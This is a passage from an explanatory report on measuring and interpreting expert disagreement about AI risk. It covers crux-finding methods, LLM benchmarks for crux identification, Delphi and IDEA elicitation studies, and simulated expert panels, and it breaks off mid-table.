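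The institute's formula for VOD uses a compromise between the two chances of a yes, the geometric mean of the odds. Maya's 40% is odds of 0.667 (0.4 divided by 0.6) and Nils's 10% is odds of 0.111. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 0.272, or a probability of 21%. Writing $\bar P$ for the compromise,

$$\mathrm{VOD} = D - \big[\bar P(c)\,D_c + \bar P(\neg c)\,D_{\neg c}\big].$$

$D$ is the current disagreement, and $D_c$ and $D_{\neg c}$ are the disagreements after a yes and after a no. The formula measures disagreement between forecasts $a$ and $b$ as $K(a,b)+K(b,a)$, the sum of what each person would gain by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. For Maya and Nils, VOD is 0.33 bits out of a current disagreement of 1.53 bits, or 22%. Measured in percentage points, the expected reduction in disagreement is 4.8 out of 19.9, or 24%.

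Neither of them believes the 21%, so an analyst should also report the result calculated with each person's own odds. With only the compromise figure, a reader wouldn't know that Maya thinks resolving the crux would barely narrow the gap.

A crux with positive VOD is convergent. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one person puts extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Learning whether the growth happened would remove 99% of their disagreement. A crux with negative VOD is divergent. Chloe and David give the same forecast now, but if a very powerful AI arrived, their forecasts would be 12.5% and 50%. The compromise between the probabilities they give for its arrival is 50%, so their expected gap is about 19 points. Someone who asked only for convergent cruxes would miss this question,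 even though it exposes their disagreement.

### Finding cruxes with conditional trees

These formulas can rank only questions that somebody has already thought of. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of getting new ones from experts. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, they interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Most interviews followed these steps:

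1. The interviewee estimates the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.
2. They list events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, that are at least 10% likely and would raise this estimate a lot.
3. They choose the best event, or combine several, and give a new estimate assuming that it has happened.
4. Keeping that assumption, they repeat the process for a later date such as 2050, and then for a third.

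The resulting tree resembles Carlsmith's chain of steps towards catastrophe, but its events can be mere warning signs, and extinction remains possible without them. The interviewers later regretted not asking how likely each event was, since VOI depends on it. They noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events instead of milder, more likely ones.

A team of writers then turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, adjusting thresholds so that neither answer was too close to certain. Making a suggestion precise sometimes changed what was being asked. One expert's warning sign was the development of AI that can plan and understand strategy, as Carlsmith had defined it. The writers instead asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed. The answer therefore depends partly on Carlsmith's judgment, just as the answer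 to LEAP's question about how its panel will vote depends partly on the panel's.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these quick scores, along with the choices of five colleagues standing in for worried experts, to select questions for a longer survey. The superforecasters eventually gave careful forecasts on 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. These are some of the results:

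| Question | Source | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with a response that doesn't reduce the risk? | Interviews | 6.3% |
| Will AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030? | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.7% |
| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence? | Platforms | 0.28% |
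| Will AI pass a particular Turing test before 2030? | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Will AI make a large share of companies' purchases by 2030? | Interviews | 0.02% |

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. For questions with later dates, the ratio was 11, but chance could more easily explain that difference.

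Eight people are too few to establish a ninefold advantage. One of them thought AI was only 0.5% likely to stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, but would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That answer scored 25% of the maximum. Without it, the question's average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%, and by a rough calculation the ninefold advantage would fall to about sixfold. No two questions had reliably different scores, so their order in the table could easily change with another eight people.

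The panel was also unusual, because all eight members put the risk of extinction at about 1% or less and had already debated it at length with worried experts. Eleven worried experts scored some of the questions, with four to six people answering each. In their scores, a popular question about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 came third out of the six with later dates. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because most of them had survived a filter for informativeness, while the researchers picked the platform questions mainly for popularity. The study is reasonable evidence that interviews followed by filtering can find questions that sceptical superforecasters consider more informative than popular ones, but it can't show how much of the advantage came from the interviews.

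Scores for single questions also don't show whether two cruxes provide much the same information. To check for this overlap, McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. Seven responded. If all four warning signs appeared, their average forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times as high. The average forecast had risen from 0.25% to 0.94% since the earlier survey, because two people had roughly quadrupled theirs. They may have changed their minds because of news in the intervening months or because they had thought through the combinations.

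### Can language models find cruxes?

The interviews, question-writing and scoring took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models could do some of it. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models choose cruxes. It used 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where the price of a bet on "yes" serves as the market's probability. Each model read up to ten news articles about a question and proposed one crux that should have an answer within a given 30-day period. Another model identified when the answer became known. The researchers then compared the average price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after.

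The VOI of a single crux can't be calculated from market prices, because prices reflect how traders reacted to the answer that arrived but not how they would have reacted to the other one. However, if prices behave like consistent forecasts and the answers cause the price changes, the average of $K(\text{price after}, \text{price before})$ over many cruxes estimates the average VOI.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Choosing a random hour in the period would score 0.007, and choosing the best hour in hindsight would score 0.129. The hindsight score isn't a fair target because it includes surprises nobody could have foreseen. But only three models did reliably better than random timing, and the small margin suggests that the models were poor at finding cruxes.

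Small differences in a crux's wording changed its score a lot. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be back by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's question required both an arrest and charges. The arrest of two suspects on 25 October moved the market sharply, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. By the time prosecutors brought charges four days later, traders had already reacted to the arrests, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

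Other news can move a price within the same two days, so some cruxes score higher than they should. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring cruxes concerned public announcements, which coincided with price changes but helped other models only modestly in predicting the final outcome. Claude's cruxes helped more. When Dai and colleagues told three other models the answers to them, the average squared error of those models' forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176. The method needs a busy market and answers within weeks, which makes it hard to apply to the question of extinction by 2100.

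In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict what their own forecasts will depend on. They had a model forecast the same event many times, compared the forecasts in pairs, and extracted the factual questions on which each pair disagreed. They counted a question as a crux if a different answer might have changed the conclusion. Separately, they asked a model to name the cruxes in advance.

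To compare the two lists, they pooled up to 25 cruxes from each, grouped those with the same meaning, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both. They then shuffled the list labels on the cruxes to see how much overlap would occur by chance.

| | Groups with cruxes from both lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 59 college basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 15 Metaculus questions | 39.9% | 70.9% |

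An overlap below chance means that the lists were mostly about different things. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model listed whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed on things like whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap between the overlap and chance by about a third. For the basketball games, the overlap was also below chance with three other families of models. Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better than asking in advance, but for basketball it still missed many of the cruxes found by comparing several forecasts.

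The cruxes named in advance could still be useful despite this result. Suppose a model forecasts an airline's bankruptcy nine times, and each forecast puts the chance that the airline will run out of cash at 50%. Reber and colleagues wouldn't count this as a crux because the forecasts don't differ on it, yet learning whether the airline will run out of cash would have high VOI. Their method finds disagreement between forecasts, while VOI depends on the uncertainty within each one. They also gave every crux equal weight and haven't tested whether the models miss the ones with high VOI. For the Metaculus questions, the model naming cruxes in advance wasn't given the web searches behind the forecasts, which could explain part of the shortfall there. In the basketball test, it was given all the same reports.

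### Do people misname their own cruxes?

The experts in McCaslin's interviews also named their cruxes in advance. They could have left out a question whose answer would change their minds, or overestimated how much the answers to the questions they named would change their views. Some indirect evidence suggests that people make such mistakes.

The five colleagues who stood in for worried experts knew those experts' views well, but their ratings of the 2030 questions tended to run opposite to the experts' own scores. The experts gave their second-highest score to a question that the researchers had drawn at random from the low-rated ones. These few answers show that people can misjudge what would persuade someone else, though they may be better at judging what would persuade themselves.

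In the institute's eight-week project with worried and sceptical forecasters, six of the cruxes that participants suggested had no VOI for the median member of either group. Each could still be a crux for the person who suggested it, and forecasters spent at most ten minutes on each. More tellingly, three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts during the project credited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Yet a question about whether many Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem had only 0.13% of the maximum VOI for the median worried participant. The poll question is narrower than the reason those three gave, so the mismatch is suggestive at best.

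A direct test would compare how much people expect an answer to change their forecasts with how much it does. McCaslin and colleagues propose doing this when their questions begin to resolve in 2030. Researchers could get results sooner by using questions that resolve within a few months. They would record what each person expects to believe after a yes and after a no, then ask for a new forecast once the answer is known. They would also need to ask what other news had changed the person's forecast in the meantime, to avoid crediting the wrong event and to find cruxes that nobody had named.

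## What does consensus in a Delphi study show?

Unlike in most surveys, experts in a Delphi study see each other's answers and reasons and can then revise their own. If they end up agreeing, the final answers may not show whether they learned from each other or some of them gave in to the majority.

### How the method works

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, developed Delphi in the 1950s. A typical study has four steps:

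1. Each expert answers the questions alone and gives reasons. The answers are anonymous, so a famous professor's view carries no extra weight and nobody loses face by changing their mind.
2. A facilitator summarises the answers, often as a median and a range, and passes on the reasons.
3. The experts read the summary and either revise their answers or keep them.
4. The facilitator repeats the second and third steps until a stopping rule ends the study. The rule can be a fixed number of rounds, a chosen level of agreement, or a point at which answers stop changing, even if the experts still disagree.

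Some disagreements exist only because one expert knows something the others don't. *The Delphi method*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, notes that the facilitator can spot such information in the first answers and share it with everyone. The experts also don't have to meet, which makes it easier to recruit people from different fields and countries. But the process is slow and can be expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts a typical three-round study at three to four months, with some experts charging several hundred dollars an hour.

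### A study of 272 experts

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* answered in September, October and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of the previous answers, other people's anonymous comments, and summaries written with the help of AI. Their earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

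The 24 risks ranged from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts qualified to rate each risk varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. They also rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable seven groups (such as developers, regulators and users) and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, and how responsible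 each group was for addressing it.

These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity, no new measures | Average chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Average chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Races between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
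| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are so close that the order of these five means little. The score is also a poor guide to how likely people think a catastrophe is. It numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and weights each by its probability $p_k$:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k.$$

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives a score of 2.55 to an example risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. An expert who expected negligible harm with probability 61.25% and catastrophic harm with probability 38.75% would give the risk the same score, despite thinking catastrophic harm nearly eight times as likely.

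The average chances of catastrophe also hide a lot of disagreement. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% measures only uncertainty about the panel's average. If about 100 experts rated this risk, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points among their individual probabilities. That is more than the average of 21.5%, and probabilities can't be negative, so many experts must have answered well below the average while others answered far above it.

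When each expert picked the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. The experts agreed much more about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. For nearly every risk, the median expert rated AI users and the affected public highly or extremely vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

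MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the results, also attributes three policy conclusions to the experts, including that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement. Some experts argued for this in their comments, but the panel didn't rate any of the three conclusions, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't ask which measures would work.

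Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The researchers give no figures for how far answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed from the start or came to agree after seeing the feedback. This is a serious gap in a Delphi study, though the researchers have made their data public, so someone could check.

### What counted as consensus

According to the methods section, the researchers declared consensus on vulnerability and responsibility when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They thought requiring 90% of experts to choose the same point was too strict, but accepting a panel split evenly across three points was too lenient. A supplement gives the second threshold as 50%, and the chart captions omit it, so it is unclear which version the researchers used for the published results.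 An item with 92% of ratings within one point of the median and 55% exactly on it would fail the rule in the methods section but pass the other two versions.

The researchers didn't apply the rule to severity because experts answered by spreading probabilities over five levels. Forcing each expert to pick one level would have hidden their uncertainty. The finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe is therefore based on averages, and the researchers note that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

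The rule also favours extreme ratings. Ratings reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable". The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That may be true, but a five-point scale would produce some of this difference by itself.

Suppose experts' underlying opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and each expert chooses the nearest rating. Those who would give a rating above 5 have to choose 5.

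| Opinions centre on | Share choosing the median | Share within one point | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 87% | No |
| 5 | 69% | 93% | Yes |

The experts disagree by the same amount in both rows, but half of the disagreement in the second row doesn't show up on the scale. Also, when the median is 5, about half the ratings must be 5, so the 50% version of the second condition is almost automatically met.

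Any cut-off for consensus makes small differences look important. When 34 people rate a risk, 31 ratings within one point of the median (91%) count as consensus, but 30 (88%) don't. Reporting the full spread of ratings would avoid this.

### Which disagreements the study can separate

The severity question is mainly about magnitude, but also about timing. An expert who is sure that AI will cause a catastrophe in 2035 and one who is sure that it never will should both give a 0% chance of catastrophe within five years. Asking the same question about 2035 and 2050 would have separated them.

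Valence is harder to infer from the answers because the severity scale measures only harm. One participant calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even if AI were making society better off overall. An optimist about AI could therefore still give a high probability of "catastrophe".

The two scenarios do provide some information about controllability. Going from no new measures to pragmatic ones lowered the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points (a 44% relative drop), and from races between developers or states by a similar amount (a 58% relative drop). But the researchers described "pragmatic" measures only briefly, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. Two experts could give different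 answers because they disagree about how well modest rules would work, or because one of them is imagining much stricter rules.

Vulnerability and responsibility deserved separate questions, since the people who suffer a harm often can't prevent it. But responsibility combines three things: whether a group should act, whether it can, and whether it helps cause the harm. One participant rated regulators only minimally responsible for AI fraud, reasoning that judges aren't responsible for the crimes they punish. Another thought regulators had an extreme responsibility to protect the public. These two might agree completely about what regulators can and should do.

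The researchers think that disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, while disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. Separate ratings for "ought to act", "able to act" and "helps to cause the harm" would have made it possible to check this. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values more than they need consensus.

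### When experts converge without learning

Early experiments with Delphi used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The procedure made group estimates more accurate, which is the best argument for using it. How much people changed their answers depended on how far they started from the group's median and from the truth. The first effect could come from deference to the majority, and the second suggests that people with worse answers learned something. Nobody can separate the two effects in a forecast of catastrophe by 2030, because the truth isn't known yet.

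In the same experiments, groups whose first answers differed more had larger average errors, so a wide spread is a useful warning. If people then move towards the median just because others are there, the spread will shrink but the error may not. That is reason enough to publish the first-round answers.

When participants see each other's reasons as well as their numbers, they can respond to the arguments and not just to how popular an answer is. Sharing reasons can also clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently. In the 272-expert study, one participant changed their rating for schools from minimally to highly vulnerable after reading others' comments about risks from interacting AI systems. The participant explained that students, teachers and administrators all use AI tools, that schools' technical resources are uneven, and that connected systems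 could leak student records.

Another participant saw that the median expert considered AI users highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, and disagreed. This person argued that attackers target developers and the companies that deploy AI, even though users often suffer the consequences. So feedback didn't persuade everyone. But the researchers chose which comments to publish partly for their variety and clarity, so we can't tell from the comments how often people changed their minds, or why. A future study could test what changes people's minds by showing a random half of the panel only the reasons and the other half only the numbers. If the numbers alone moved people just as much, the reasons would explain little of the change.

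A panel can also reach consensus because dissenters drop out. Suppose 85 of 100 experts are within a point of the median and 15 are not, so the panel falls short of the 90% needed for consensus. By the last round, 21 have dropped out, the same share as in the 272-expert study. If 9 of them were dissenters, perhaps tired of explaining their answers, then 73 of the remaining 79 agree, or 92%, and the panel has reached consensus without anyone changing their mind.

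The researchers don't compare the first answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed, so there is no direct evidence that this happened. But the effect could be large. If the final ratings came only from people who finished, 90% agreement among them could mean that as few as 71% of the original panel agreed, assuming everyone who left disagreed. Publishing the last answers from those who left would narrow the range of possible agreement across the original panel.

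Agreement also depends on who takes part. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Almost all of the 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who think the risks are small are less likely to choose that work. The researchers cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Experts who share colleagues and sources may also agree before the first round begins.

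The choice of raters may have affected the study's rankings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when everyone named their top three concerns, but 20th by severity, which only the relevant specialists rated. The two questions also differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from who answered.

### When people answer different questions

Participants were unsure what the $100 billion threshold covered. Some treated it as a total over five years, equal to $20 billion a year, and pointed out that AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks already cost more than that. Someone picturing a single disaster would give a much lower probability than someone counting the accumulated cost of ordinary crime, even if both had the same expectations about AI. One participant asked whether harm meant the total, or only what AI added compared with a world without it. Another asked where to put a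 loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which fell between "severe" and "catastrophic".

The researchers had tested their scale on six people, who talked through their reasoning as they answered. Experts still read the questions about the welfare of AI systems so inconsistently that the researchers left the answers out of the main charts. More rounds can help if people discuss what a question means, but panel members can also agree on a number while having different events in mind.

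Clarifying a question can show how much its ambiguity affected the answers. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to simulate panels of experts and compared their estimates with those of human experts assessing a ransomware attack. They traced one systematic gap to uncertainty about what a question asked people to assume. When they clarified the question and reran the simulation, the estimates were consistent, so the apparent disagreement about cybersecurity came at least partly from the wording.

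### Can language models replace the panel?

Lorenz and Fritz's method replaces everyone in a Delphi study with language models. Each simulated expert receives a persona describing the kind of specialist it should imitate, then gives an estimate with reasons. Another model acts as facilitator and returns an anonymous summary, after which the simulated experts revise their estimates. The process is cheap enough to repeat whenever new evidence arrives. Researchers can also remove a piece of evidence and see how the answers change, which would take far too long with a human panel.

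To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from other systems' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and real scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a guess based on the other systems' average. But the test used only one round, so it provides no evidence that the Delphi feedback helped. The simulated experts were also overconfident, since the ranges they considered plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

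Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human panels, two on cybersecurity and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where all the panels were least certain. Many questions about AI's future effects are of this kind, so agreement on the easier quantities is only modestly reassuring.

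An average can be accurate even if the simulated experts are all alike. That is no use to someone studying disagreement. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave GPT-4o 2,368 personas with economic expertise and asked it to repeat 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has nearly 60 human respondents in a typical round. The simulated panel was about as accurate as the human one. But its members barely disagreed, as the typical standard deviations of their inflation forecasts show:

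| Forecast for | Human forecasters | Simulated forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.164 points | 0.030 points |
| Next year | 0.243 points | 0.041 points |
| Two years ahead | 0.255 points | 0.039 points |
| Long term | 0.210 points | 0.009 points |

In a typical round, at least half of the simulated forecasters gave exactly the same long-term figure. Giving them personas made no measurable difference to accuracy, compared with 100 forecasts made without personas. Every simulated forecaster used GPT-4o and had the same central bank press release and economic data, whereas human forecasters have their own models and sources. A panel built from several newer models might disagree more, but that disagreement would reflect how the models differ, which need not match how economists differ.

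This would badly distort any split of a panel's forecast variance into disagreement and individual uncertainty. For long-term inflation, the variance between the simulated forecasters is less than 1/500 of the variance between the human ones. If each forecaster's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, disagreement would make up 52% of the total variance for the human panel and 0.2% for the simulated one. A researcher who saw only the simulated panel would conclude that economists agree about inflation and that almost all the variance comes from their individual uncertainty.

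A panel of simulated experts like this would also make a Delphi study useless for studying disagreement, because it could satisfy a 90% consensus rule in the first round, before anyone had seen any feedback. Researchers could tell half the simulated experts to be optimists and the other half to be pessimists, but they would then be measuring disagreement they had written into the instructions.

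## Does the IDEA protocol keep disagreement visible?

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) is a version of Delphi in which experts discuss their answers with each other but don't have to agree. It began as a response to Australian government requests for better judgments about biosecurity, and researchers have since used it for ecology, geopolitics and the risks of AI.

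Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

1. Investigate: each expert researches the questions and answers them privately. They can consult anyone except the rest of the panel.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows everyone's answers under code names, picks out contrasting ones, and asks what could make the true figure very high or very low.
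3. Estimate: each expert answers again, privately.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second answers with a formula, usually a simple average.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning. Experts give their final answers privately and aren't aiming for consensus, so they should feel less of the pressure to agree that can distort Delphi rounds. Hemming and colleagues recommend reporting every expert's final answer alongside the average, so readers can see how much the experts still disagree.

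### The four-step question

When the answer is a quantity, IDEA asks for four numbers in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give the extremes of their range before their best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The width of an expert's range shows within-forecaster uncertainty, and the distance between experts' best guesses shows between-forecaster disagreement.

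The ranges aren't comparable at first, because one expert may be 60% sure of theirs and another 95% sure. The analyst therefore stretches or shrinks them all to one confidence level, often 80%. If $B$ is the best guess, $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest values, $C$ is the expert's own confidence and $S$ is the shared level, the new range runs from

$$B - (B-L)\frac{S}{C} \quad\text{to}\quad B + (U-B)\frac{S}{C}.$$

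Suppose an expert's best guess is 40, and they are 60% confident that the true value is between 20 and 70. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from 40 to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes $40 - 20 \times 1.33$, or about 13, and the upper end becomes $40 + 30 \times 1.33$, or about 80.

This conversion is rough. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the 80% range would be about 10 to 86. The experts see their converted ranges before the second round and can change any that don't match their beliefs. The conversion replaces the confidence level each expert chose, but Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that people are less overconfident when they have to choose one.

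IDEA drops the fourth question when experts estimate the probability of a single event, because that probability is already a degree of belief and few people can say how confident they are in it.

The usual way of averaging the answers can hide disagreement. Suppose one expert's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90. Averaging the lower ends and upper ends separately gives 45 to 55, a narrow range that neither expert believes. Combining their full probability distributions would show two separate peaks. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the ends performed poorly against this alternative in large comparisons, but they still recommend it because it is quick and easy to explain.

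### Tests on questions with known answers

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how warm the water would be. Seventy-six people completed the first round and 58 the second. The researchers divided participants at random into eight groups, which held their discussions by email over ten days.

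Once the true figures were available, the researchers scored how close each best guess was, how wide each range was, and how often the ranges contained the truth. The groups' averages almost always scored better than individuals' judgments, and the second round improved both.

Part of the improvement came from correcting mistakes. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would see, on average, in two minutes at a particular reef (the answer was 0.14). One participant replaced a guess of 60 with 0.6 after noticing an error, and another lowered their guess after checking where the reef was. In one group, the average fell from 10.16 to 0.32, although only three members changed their answers. All but one of that group had first guessed 0.5 or less, so most of the apparent disagreement came from a single answer. Two other questions were ambiguous, which seems to have caused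 much of the variation in the first answers to them. Disagreement caused by mistakes or ambiguous wording doesn't reflect different beliefs about the reef, so nothing is lost by removing it.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report a larger test in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. It came from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 people in groups of about ten answered some of 155 yes-or-no questions about world events. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which here is twice the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores $2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.18$. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

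Most participants' average scores improved after discussion, and their ranges became narrower. But nobody answered twice without a discussion in between, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Those who commented and shared the most material tended to be the most accurate, but they may have been more knowledgeable to begin with.

Narrower ranges are an improvement only if they still contain the truth as often as they should. In the same data, people with narrower ranges weren't reliably more accurate or better calibrated. A confident dissenter may be right, but the group should judge the dissenter's reasons rather than their confidence.

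Both tests used questions whose answers were known within about a year. The tests are good evidence that discussion helps with such questions, but weaker evidence that it improves long-range forecasts about AI.

### One AI system, two interpretations

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used IDEA in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025) to link AI systems' results on a cybersecurity test to real-world risk. The test, Cybench, ranks tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. For each of five tasks, experts imagined an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. They then estimated the chance that a criminal group using this AI would succeed at developing malicious software, one step of an attack on a large company. Forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25%.

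The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven finished the two-hour workshop, in two groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five minutes to discuss and two and a half to revise. The researchers excluded two of the seven for misunderstanding the question. These are the estimates from the other five:

| Fastest team's time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A (three experts), before → after discussion | Group B (two experts), before → after discussion | Gap between the groups' averages, in points |
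|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27–35% → 28% | 25–25.5% → 25.5% | 5.4 → 2.5 |
| 42 minutes | 35–55% → 35–45% | 27–30% → 27–28% | 15.5 → 14.2 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 30–50% → 32–45% | 30% → 30% | 10.0 → 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 40–60% → 55–60% | 32–35% → 33% | 18.2 → 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 65–75% → 70–75% | 37–38% → 38% | 32.5 → 33.7 |

Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group, but left the groups further apart on the two hardest tasks. The five final estimates for the hardest task average 58%, which is 12 points below the lowest estimate in Group A and 20 points above the highest in Group B.

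The experts' reasons explain the gap. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that test tasks are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real operations involve many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Both groups were imagining AI with the same test results but disagreed about what those results mean outside the test, so more data on how quickly AI is improving at Cybench wouldn't have settled the disagreement. Murray and colleagues suggest studies that directly measure how much AI helps people with realistic tasks.

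Having two groups made this disagreement easy to see, but it may also have created some of it. The groups discussed each task before moving on to the next, so even their "before" estimates reflected earlier discussions. Before the last discussion, one member of Group B wrote that earlier discussions had persuaded them to focus on how realistic a task was instead of how hard it was. With so few experts, the more worried ones could also have ended up in the same group by chance. Bringing the groups together at the end would have shown whether either group could persuade the other.

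Some of the remaining differences may have come from ambiguity in the question. Experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or just once. Several answered with slightly different assumptions. The workshop also asked for one probability instead of a range, so the results don't show how unsure each expert was.

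### Fifty estimates for one kind of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine models of cyber risk. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Human experts estimated AI's effects for one model, which covers ransomware attacks (digital extortion) on small and medium-sized businesses.

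Nine experts answered on their own, met for an online discussion led by superforecasters, and then answered again. The model has ten factors, and the experts considered each at five levels of AI capability, so one round could require 50 estimates. Each estimate was a four-step question, so two rounds could require 400 numbers from each person. The researchers reduced the work by leaving out attack steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Even so, Murray, Barrett and colleagues say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. By comparison, Hemming's guide is designed for at most 20 to 30 questions.

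The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while the spread for probabilities stayed about the same. Because a probability can't exceed 100% but a cost has no upper limit, the narrower spread for probabilities doesn't necessarily mean that the experts understood them better. The researchers' summary doesn't compare the two rounds, so it is unclear how much the discussion changed the spread.

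Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. They suggest that experts with low correlations may be overconfident or underconfident. That would follow if everyone had the same information, but an expert who knows something the others don't should be far from the average and sure of their answer.

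The discussion produced reasons on both sides:

| Factor | Why AI might have a large effect | Why it might have a small effect |
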